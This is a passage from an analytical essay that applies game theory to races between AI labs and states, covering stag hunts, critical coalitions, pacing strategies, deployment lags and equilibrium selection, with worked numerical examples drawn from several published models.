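The curve has to be steep in the middle, because it starts above the diagonal, falls below it at 2, and can only get back above it by rising faster than the diagonal. Cooper and John's condition is that several equilibria are possible only if the curve has a slope of at least one somewhere, meaning that a player responds to extra care from its rival with at least as much extra care of its own. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee several equilibria. A slope above one at an equilibrium does, because the curve must then cross the diagonal again on both sides of that equilibrium.

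Cooper and John illustrate the special case of a slope of exactly one with an example from the economist John Bryant, in which output depends on the effort of whoever works least. Nobody gains by working harder than the others, so every shared level of effort up to some maximum is an equilibrium.

Complements with a gentler slope still magnify outside pressure. Suppose two players are at 8, where the slope is one half, and a subsidy makes one of them want to add 0.3. Once each has adjusted to the other, the subsidised player takes 0.4 more care and the other takes 0.2 more, so the total increase is twice the original push. Both return to 8 if the subsidy ends, whereas a push past 5 in the steep part of the curve could move them permanently.

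### Complements without a second equilibrium

In an early formal model of an AI race, the teams' safety choices are complements, but there is only one symmetric equilibrium. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each of n teams a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

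When no team knows any capability, including its own, the symmetric equilibrium is s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. If all the teams have the same safety level and one cuts its own slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth se. It also loses 1/n per unit, because it would have won one race in n anyway and now wins it less safely. The gain grows with the common safety level, because winning is worth more when disaster is less likely, but the loss stays the same, so the two are equal at only one level.

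In this model, one team's caution still encourages the other's. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5. If one team raised its level to 0.6, the other's best response would be about 0.56. Because the second team only partly matches the increase, both would drift back to 0.5 unless something kept the first team at 0.6.

The damage ratio d can be expressed as a level of enmity e. If a safe defeat is worth nothing and a disaster is worth −D, then e equals 1/(1+d), so greater damage makes a rival's victory look better by comparison. For two teams with μ at 0.5, equilibrium safety rises steadily with the damage ratio, from 0.25 when d is 0 to 0.5 when it is 1, 0.75 when it is 2, and complete safety from 3 upwards. There is no range of d in which both full caution and full recklessness are possible outcomes.

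This is surprising, because the model shares the worked example's assumption that only the winner's conduct matters. But here the teams can move in small steps. Suppose μ is still 0.5, the damage is four times the prize, and the teams have only two safety levels, 1 and 0.8. A team at 0.8 beats a team at 1 in 82 per cent of races and causes a disaster in 20 per cent of its wins. Both outcomes are stable because the ratio of damage to prize, 4, lies between the thresholds of about 0.95 and 6.1. With a prize of 100, two teams at 0.8 get −40 each, and a team that moves to 1 alone gets about −48.

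If the teams can instead choose any safety level, a team that moves from 0.8 to only 0.85 gets about −37.5, which is better than staying at 0.8. Its rival then has reason to move up too, and the only symmetric equilibrium is full safety. The reckless equilibrium existed only because the teams could not be slightly more careful.

Some precautions can be adjusted by degrees, as when a lab lengthens its tests by a day, but an agreement not to build a particular system is close to all or nothing. A stag hunt may therefore describe a proposed halt better than it describes everyday decisions about safety spending. There can still be two equilibria when precautions vary by degree, if contributions strengthen each other enough. In Cooper and John's example of a shared production process, multiple equilibria are more likely when each person's effort makes the others' effort more productive and when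 the returns to their own effort diminish slowly.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either's capability and about 67 per cent if both teams know both. When capabilities are known, the stronger team always wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions if its rival is close behind and all of them if its lead is long enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on this full-information version of the model.

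Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Players in the worked example likewise accept −60 each because being careful alone would bring −80.

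According to the same article, competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution, and all of them may end up better off. Caution is then a complement, meaning that more of it from one company encourages more from the others, but this can happen even with a single equilibrium. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the second team also becomes more careful when the first does. The economists' interest in commitment devices suggests a prisoner's dilemma with degrees of caution more than a stag hunt, because firms in a stag hunt would need assurance about each other rather than binding commitments.

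Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how far rivals would follow a lab that slowed down. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them own. Each lab adds its own danger to the total, so a lab that slows down improves everyone's chance of survival by the same factor whatever its rivals do. Its restraint can therefore change how fast the others choose to go only through the contest for the prize.

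When one lab slows, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, a head start also adds more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to hurry. Gan finds that when the labs' speeds are nearly equal, one lab's caution encourages the others' if the prize is more than N(N−2) times what a lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. This is always true for two labs. The prize must be more than 3 times as large for three labs, and more than 8 times for four.

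Gan's main example has three labs and a prize exactly 3 times as large, so the other labs don't respond to a little restraint by one lab, but they do respond to a great deal. If one lab cuts its research share from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent. If a rule held all three at 0.06 per cent, the probability would fall to 6 per cent. These are scenario figures, not estimates, and Gan doesn't prove that the racing equilibrium is the only one. But mutual caution at 0.06 per cent is not an equilibrium, because each lab would gain by speeding up.

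The labs' motives largely explain this. They count only the loss of their own business, and a lab that loses a safe race keeps a business worth a third of the prize, so the damage ratio, as defined in the simple race, is one third. The ratio would be much higher if the labs' leaders also cared about their own lives or anyone else's.

### How many must be careful before the rest follow

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. Terrorists in Malta had checked in the bag containing the bomb, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still depends on screening by every airline that passes bags to it. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use this problem to study precautions among many players.

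In their example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own, and a 10 per cent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening is worth 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because a bomb in a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. The example has no race or prize, but as before, caution is a complement because a precaution is worth less when someone else has already created the danger.

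With ten airlines instead of two, the figure of 180 hardly changes, since a bomb can destroy only one plane. A computer network is different because one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and ten computers, protecting one's own machine is worth 200 if all the others are protected and about 77 if none are. As the network grows, the second figure falls towards zero, so mutual neglect becomes stable even when protection is very cheap. AI catastrophes that harm everyone are more like the infection than the bomb, so additional reckless labs would make a reckless equilibrium harder to leave.

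With vaccination, one person's caution discourages another's. A perfect vaccine protects a person from everybody else, so it is most valuable when few others have had it. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a more general paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, find a single equilibrium in such cases. They find two only when protection is partial and a careful player remains exposed to careless ones. El Al moved from partial to complete protection by screening transferred bags as well as its own. A lab has no comparable precaution if a rival's superintelligence could end the world.

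When both outcomes are stable, it may take only some of the players switching to caution to move everyone from the bad outcome to the good one. Heal and Kunreuther define a *critical coalition* as a group whose switch to caution makes caution the best choice for everyone outside it. Suppose protection costs 100 in the network of ten computers. It is worth about 106 to an owner when six of the others are unprotected and about 96 when seven are, so owners will pay for it only if at most six others are unprotected. If three owners protect their machines, each of the remaining seven has six unprotected others and will pay for protection too. If protection costs 150, seven owners must protect their machines before the last three will.

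The worked example extends to a race in the same way. Let there be five rivals, and let a reckless one be nine times as likely to win as any careful one, which keeps q at 0.9 for each pair. A player with four careful rivals stays careful once the damage exceeds about 2.6 times the prize. Each rival that turns reckless raises that requirement by about 5.5, so a player with four reckless rivals needs a damage ratio of about 24.6 before it will be careful. Between 2.6 and 24.6 both outcomes are stable, and the size of the smallest critical coalition depends on the damage:

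| Damage ratio | Most reckless rivals a careful player will tolerate | Smallest group that tips the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 of 5 |

Greater damage makes mutual caution easier to reach even when mutual recklessness remains stable, because fewer players have to turn cautious first. At a damage ratio of 20, one player who turns cautious can lead the other four to do the same, provided they see the change and can still respond. If they don't follow, that player loses about 2.5 on a prize of 100. At a ratio of 10, three players have to turn cautious together. If the other two stay reckless, the three are still better off than when everyone was reckless, with about −167 each instead of −184, but any one of them could gain about 5 by turning reckless again.

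Real rivals differ in how much they endanger each other. Heal and Kunreuther characterise the smallest critical coalition as those whose neglect does the most harm to everybody else, and they prove that it is also the cheapest to win over. In a technology race, this would favour first winning over the few rivals that create most of the danger, rather than collecting as many signatures as possible.

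## Races that unfold over time

In a one-shot game, rivals cannot respond to one another. A real race may take years, and rivals may notice and respond when one of them speeds up or slows down. Their responses can protect mutual caution, because rivals can punish a player that cheats. They can also keep a reckless race going, because a player that slows down may simply be overtaken.

### Retaliation before the finish

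Even in a race with one decisive winner, the threat of retaliation can deter acceleration if nobody knows which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country model by letting each country choose in every round whether to accelerate. Each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress.

In the one-shot example of this model, accelerating against a careful rival was worth 32, so a shared loss of 20 was too small to prevent it. A repeated version keeps the same payoffs but gives each round a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, with no interim returns. Both countries follow the strategy of Skyrms's retaliators, known as a *grim trigger* because one reckless act ends caution for good.

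If a country cheats, there is only a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives while its rival is still going slowly. Otherwise the rival speeds up too, the advantage disappears, and both live with the danger from then on. Staying careful is worth 60 and cheating about 43, so neither country cheats. For this to hold, the shared cost has to exceed only 3.2 instead of 32. Accelerating from the start is still an equilibrium, so here too repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

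The threat works only if a country finds out that its rival has accelerated. With these numbers, a country that could accelerate unnoticed for nine rounds would still do slightly better to stay careful, but one that could do so for ten rounds would do better to accelerate.

The returns countries earn before AGI arrives can undermine the agreement. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely in any one round, the grim trigger works if two careful countries earn more per round than two reckless ones. Careful countries might well earn less, since faster development brings better products sooner. Suppose two reckless countries earn 5 each per round, and a country that cheats earns 6 in the round when it cheats. If two careful countries earn 4 each, the agreement still holds. If they earn 3 each, it fails, because cheating is worth about 89 and staying careful 87.

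This result depends on the danger arriving only with AGI itself. When AGI is far off, the catastrophe is also far off, but the interim returns start immediately. A technology that is already dangerous while it improves would have to be modeled differently.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race with no finish line. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's *capability* is the total progress it has made. The *frontier* is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A *safety threshold* represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, so firms can advance faster than the threshold.

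There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe arrives, which may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A constant hazard of 0.9, for example, gives about a 59 per cent chance of catastrophe within one unit of time. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, each unit of a firm's progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm can see the other's capability at all times and change speed whenever it likes.

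Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. Under *racing*, the reckless choice, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, the careful choice, two firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead decides when to slow down so the other can do so.

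Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the true, changing hazard. In their main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
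| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the safety threshold. Equilibrium is also a stricter requirement here than in a one-shot game, because each strategy must be a best response from every position, including those the firms would never reach by following their strategies.

The two cutoffs come from how fast profits grow. In the example, a firm's profits grow at these rates:

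| Own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Race** | 1.5 | 1 |

If both firms switch from racing to pacing, each gives up 0.5 of growth, which is the lower cutoff. If only one switches, it gives up 1, which is the upper cutoff. At an effective hazard of 0.9, slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the rival slows down too.

The table also shows why the firms must be able to watch each other. A firm that raced while its rival went on pacing would gain 1 in growth, which outweighs a hazard of 0.9. Under the pacing strategies, the rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind, so the firm can't get this gain. Each firm is then choosing between pacing together and racing together, and pacing together is better.

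To illustrate why the rival's response matters, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. Suppose the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races and draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 times its current profit rate. Racing from the start would have made them worth 0.3448, so slowing down was not worthwhile. If the rival instead begins pacing once it has caught up, the same formulas give slowing down a value of about 0.370. The leader's capabilities and the danger it faces are the same in both cases, so whether it should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do.

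In this model, the hazard relative to profit growth plays the same role as the damage ratio in the one-shot game. A catastrophe always costs a firm all its future profits, so the size of the damage can't vary separately. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1−g)β. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, β would be zero and the coexistence region would shrink to a point. Here two stable outcomes depend on rivalry as well as danger, because the rival's progress makes a firm lose more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together.

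Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that pace give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is the only stable choice. Lowering g to 0.05 raises the cutoffs to 0.95 and 1.9, so only racing is stable. The model treats g as fixed, but real labs do much of the safety research themselves and might do more or less of it if they slowed down. More patient firms also find pacing easier when the hazard grows during a race, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

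Even firms that intend to pace may race if they start too far above the threshold. If they pause, existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up, and profits stop growing in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, two firms that are level will wait only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing opens a gap that large in about an eighth of a unit of time. The example discounts the future very heavily, and patient firms would wait longer. But an agreement to slow down can still come too late, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

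Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, which bases the threat of a race on past behaviour, can't sustain pacing where the simpler strategies fail. For a wide range of profit functions, and a hazard that never exceeds (1−g) times the gain from a firm's own progress, permanent pacing is possible only if both firms always prefer it to racing together. Below the lower cutoff they don't, so the threat of a race doesn't deter racing.

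### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, the *deployment lag*, before it starts to earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that abandons pacing can therefore race unnoticed during the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

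With a constant hazard and the numbers from their main example, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

If one unit were a year, a hazard of 0.9 would allow a lag of about seven months, and a hazard of 0.6 about one month. These figures are only illustrative, since firms in this example value a profit a year away at only 5 per cent of a profit today, but they show that secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, a firm wouldn't want to race against a pacing rival even if the rival never found out.

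Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard. When two firms are level and one is sure to race, the other can't lower the frontier by slowing down, so it would fall behind without becoming any safer. The RAND and LessWrong models have no upper threshold for the same reason. The version without a lag has an upper cutoff because a leader can hold the frontier back, at least until its rival catches up. When the hazard is high enough, the leader gains by doing so even against a rival that will never slow down.

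Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The case for doing so may be stronger than it is in their model, which assumes a hidden system is harmless until release. If an unreleased system could cause a catastrophe, the danger would begin before the rival had anything to respond to.

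### When stopping is final

Pacing firms can speed up again at any moment, which is partly why each has to worry about the other. Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had analysed a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. In that model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have already built.

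If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outgrows the gain from further progress, there is no equilibrium in which both race forever. Once the hazard matches the rate at which a firm can raise its profits by continuing alone, a firm whose rival has stopped for good would choose to stop too. Each firm knows this about the other, so either can end the race by stopping first. This eliminates the reckless equilibrium because a firm that stops for good leaves its rival in no doubt about what it will do next. Slowing down doesn't have the same effect, since the firm may speed up again.

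Competing firms still develop the technology further than a single firm would, but not always by much. In one of the paper's examples, technology lowers the production costs of two competing firms. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 0.51 units of time, and two competitors stop by 0.59 at the latest.

The endless race can return if news travels slowly. With a constant hazard of 1, a race lasts one unit of time on average before catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh set the gain from a firm's own progress at 0.5, the harm from its rival's progress at 0.25 and the discount rate at 0.1. A firm's payoff per unit of current profit is then 10 if both firms stop together, about 1.2 if both race for ever, and about 0.7 if it stops while its rival never does.

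With these numbers, racing for ever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow detection creates a stag hunt. But the race would last only one unit on average, so even poor monitoring rules out the equilibrium of racing for ever. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing on.

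Doubt about the rival does more damage than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news of a stop takes two units of time on average, their formulas divide the possibilities as follows:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 per cent | Firms always race until catastrophe |
| About 9 to 17 per cent | Stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria |
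| Above about 17 per cent | Firms that are willing to stop usually do |

At 50 per cent, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most about a 4 per cent chance of racing for ever. The firms need very little trust here, again because stopping together is worth so much more than racing on. They would need more trust if the difference were smaller.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can at first make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. When news is slow, both firms can stop immediately without waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each does better to keep racing until it has that confirmation, so neither stops first. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6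 units.

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the technology stays just as dangerous after both firms stop, they have less reason to stop, and a danger that is severe but no longer growing can't end the race. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage then makes the race longer, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems also stay dangerous during a pause, but only until safety catches up, so greater danger still favours caution. The effect of greater danger on caution thus depends on whether waiting makes anyone safer.

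### A rival that is behind

In the pacing strategies, a firm that is behind races to catch up, which does no harm because only the frontier creates danger. A laggard is more worrying if it can cause a catastrophe itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology step by step. In every period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster, but the risk of any given version falls as the state's knowledge grows. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without risk.

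As in *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A laggard that deploys now gambles with technology it barely understands. If it waits, it may catch up and then achieve the same performance more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime. It gambles if it has high enmity and a fair chance of success, and otherwise it waits. A laggard far behind waits because its chance of winning is too small to justify the risk.

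A close race can be safer than an unequal one. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, because it no longer has to gamble, but rises when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because it then begins to deploy. Roussel and colleagues also found that a laggard may race while the leader holds back, but the states in their model choose only once, so the laggard can't wait to see whether it catches up.

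A modest improvement in the technology's safety can raise the overall chance of disaster in this model. In one example, losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. When deploying the most powerful version available carries a risk above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state does so until it has mastered the technology. When the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Further safety improvements then reduce the chance of disaster, since both states are already taking the risk.

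The published results focus on the safest equilibrium in each case, so they show how safe such races can be rather than how safe they will be. Stafford and colleagues add in a footnote that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. In that range, states hold back from the riskier versions if and only if they expect their rival to do the same. This model was built for a different purpose, but it produces the same pattern as the one-shot stag hunt.

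### Does greater damage deter anyone?

In most of these models, greater danger makes caution easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about a race to deploy AGI, because the shared damage cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The first player to deploy wins the whole prize if the system is safe, and the other gets little or nothing.

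Suppose the prize is 100, the damage is 500, deployment costs 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. The leader expects 80 from the prize, minus 100 in expected damage and 10 for deployment, for a total of −30. The follower expects −100. If the damage is 5,000 instead, the leader expects −930 and the follower −1,000. Leading is better by 70 in both cases, so the greater damage does not weaken the incentive to lead.

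The paper calls the range of prizes for which a player deploys despite expecting to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed the "suicide region". With damage of 500, the region runs from a prize of 12.5 to one of 137.5. With damage of 5,000, it extends to about 1,260. Greater damage therefore does not change how the players race, but it widens the range of prizes for which they expect racing to leave them worse off.

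Confidence in one's own safety work adds to the pressure to race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. With damage of 500, leading is better than following by 120 instead of 70, and this advantage grows with the damage. The players most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore hurry the most. The paper also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability or sharing of the prize.

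The arithmetic is right, but it compares leading with following, and there is a follower only if somebody deploys. If the rival would also wait, the alternative to deploying is that nobody does. Counting that as 0, and giving each player an even chance of being first if both rush, the full set of payoffs with damage of 500 is:

| Own choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
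| **Deploy** | −30 | −65 |

This is a stag hunt, and the size of the damage matters again, because deploying against a waiting rival is the better choice only when the damage is below 350. Above that, mutual waiting is stable, and greater damage makes it more stable. The paper is right that greater damage never makes mutual haste unstable. The suicide region, the range of prizes for which both outcomes are stable, widens as the damage grows because mutual waiting becomes stable for prizes that would have led both sides to deploy if the damage were smaller.

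The paper makes nearly the same point about nuclear weapons. If neither side strikes, the status quo continues, so the minimum prize that would justify a first strike rises with the damage. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the formula for this minimum is the same as the formula for the top of the suicide region. The paper treats AGI differently because it assumes by default that the rival will accelerate. It uses this assumption to distinguish its model from the RAND model, which it reads as describing the choice before a race begins.

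The existence of a race doesn't show what one side would do if the other stopped. The paper notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of catastrophe. That acceleration is consistent with the paper's model, but it is equally consistent with a stag hunt in which each side expects the other to keep racing.

A better defence of the cancellation argument is that waiting rarely lasts for ever. Suppose both players plan to wait until research has cut the chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent. The leader would then expect 60 and the follower −25, or 17.5 on average if each is equally likely to be first. A player that deployed a moment sooner would be certain to lead and would expect nearly 60. Its rival has the same incentive to deploy earlier still. Earlier deployment is more dangerous, but leading remains better than following, so neither player keeps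 to the plan. Mutual waiting is stable in the table only because the players there wait indefinitely.

Pacing avoids this problem because no single moment decides the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that jumps ahead gains only what it can earn before its rival responds, and the rival stays in business. In the race to deploy AGI, the first move decides the outcome and the rival cannot respond. According to the preemption paper, a player that could verify through monitoring that its rival was years from being able to deploy could go back to asking whether deployment was worth the danger. The pressure to go first would return as the rival drew closer.

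The cancellation argument therefore fits a rival that has already decided to deploy, or the final stage of a race to build a system that would prevent all later ones. It fits less well when rivals release a series of models, can see each other's progress and can respond if one speeds up, or when both could wait indefinitely and each would know if the other stopped waiting. In those cases the damage matters, because one side can keep the other waiting by waiting itself.

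## Which outcome prevails when both are stable

In the worked example, a reckless player beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in a fifth of its wins. Mutual caution and mutual recklessness are then both stable at any damage ratio between 1.22 and 15, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't favour either. Roussel and colleagues say the outcome in this situation depends on diplomatic trust and how states signal their intentions. Game theorists use theories of *equilibrium selection* to try to say more specifically which outcome players should expect.

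### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In the worked example, mutual caution is always payoff-dominant. With a prize of 100, two careful players each get 50, while two reckless players each get 40 minus 20 times the damage ratio.

One argument for expecting the payoff-dominant outcome is that players who know they would talk each other into it if they met don't need to meet. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. They test the argument with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you think the stranger is at least 90 per cent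 likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

That 90 per cent is a *critical belief*. In a race, the critical belief is the least probability of the rival being careful at which it pays to be careful oneself. With a prize of 100, caution gains a player 18d − 22 if the rival is careful and costs it 30 − 2d if the rival is reckless. The two balance when the probability that the rival is careful equals

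(0.3 − 0.02d) / (0.08 + 0.16d).

| Damage ratio (d) | Gain from caution if the rival is careful | Cost of caution if the rival is reckless | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 27 | 84% |
| 2 | 14 | 26 | 65% |
| 2.6 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 50% |
| 5 | 68 | 20 | 23% |
| 10 | 158 | 10 | 6% |

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff when the rival is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a rival, recklessness adds 26 percentage points to a player's chance of winning the prize and 10 to the chance of catastrophe. Caution is therefore risk-dominant when the damage ratio is above 2.6, and recklessness is risk-dominant when it is below 2.6.

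Harsanyi and Selten justified even odds by imagining an observer who knows the payoffs but not how much the rival trusts the player, and who therefore treats every level of trust from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. When the damage is five times the prize, the rival will be careful if its trust is above 23 per cent. The observer therefore thinks the rival is 77 per cent likely to be careful, well above the 23 per cent a player needs to choose caution. When the damage is twice the prize, the observer's estimate falls to 35 per cent, below the 65 per cent a player needs.

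Harsanyi and Selten's full theory still selects caution when the damage is twice the prize, because it ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance. According to van Damme and Carlsson, Harsanyi and Selten knew that the justification for this ranking was questionable.

The speed advantage affects risk dominance much less than it affects the upper threshold. In general, caution becomes risk-dominant at

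d = (2 − p)(q − 1/2)/p − 1.

If q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the upper threshold rises from 15 to 195, but the point at which caution becomes risk-dominant rises only from 2.6 to 3.4. When reckless players are faster, a player's own caution reduces the danger more against a cautious rival and less against a reckless one, and on average these two effects cancel. The upper threshold can therefore make recklessness look more secure than it is. With q at 0.99 and damage a hundred times the prize, mutual recklessness is still an equilibrium, but each player will choose recklessness only if about 99 per cent sure that the other will too.

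The same is true of the RAND and LessWrong models, in which mutual recklessness remains stable however large the damage. In both, caution becomes risk-dominant at exactly twice the damage that first makes the race a stag hunt. In the RAND example, the race becomes a stag hunt at a shared damage of 32, and caution becomes risk-dominant at 64.

With more than two players, different selection rules give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about whether rivals act alike. In the race with five rivals described earlier, each player is careful above a damage ratio of about 3.4 if it gives even odds to all its rivals being careful or all being reckless. The threshold is about 8.5 if it expects each rival to choose independently, with even odds of being careful or reckless. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure gives about 4.7. Under all of these rules, the damage ratio must be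 higher with five rivals than with two before caution is the safer choice.

### Reasoning from uncertain estimates

So far, both players have known the damage ratio exactly, and each has known that the other knows it. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson showed that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can leave only one outcome. They studied *global games*, in which each player receives its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

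Suppose each player privately estimates the damage ratio and acts as if its estimate were correct. Each thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 of its own. Whatever the rival does, caution is best if the ratio is above 15 and recklessness is best if it is below 1.22. Neither player rules out a ratio in either range.

A player whose estimate is 14.5 should be careful if there is at least a 0.4 per cent chance that the rival will be careful. The player thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival's estimate is above 15, in which case the rival will certainly be careful. So the player is careful too, and the same reasoning works for any estimate down to about 14.02.

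The rival can work this out too, so both know that anyone with an estimate above 14.02 will be careful. That makes caution the better choice for any estimate above about 13.05. The boundary falls to 6.4 after ten rounds of this reasoning and to 2.9 after twenty.

The boundary stops at a damage ratio of 2.6. A player whose estimate is exactly on the boundary thinks the rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, and so is 50 per cent confident that the rival will be careful. That isn't enough to make caution worthwhile when the damage ratio is below 2.6.

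Recklessness spreads upwards in the same way. Players with estimates below 1.22 are certain to be reckless, which makes recklessness the better choice up to 1.72, then 2.01, then 2.20, and eventually 2.6. The only pattern of behaviour left is for players to be careful if their estimates are above 2.6 and reckless if they are below it. More accurate estimates make each step smaller but don't change where the process ends.

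The result is the same as risk dominance, but it no longer depends on an imaginary observer. Strangely, two players who both estimate the damage ratio at 5 are careful because of a chain of reasoning that starts at 15, a value neither considers remotely likely. If both instead estimate it at 2, they are reckless, although each would be careful if it could be sure the other would be too.

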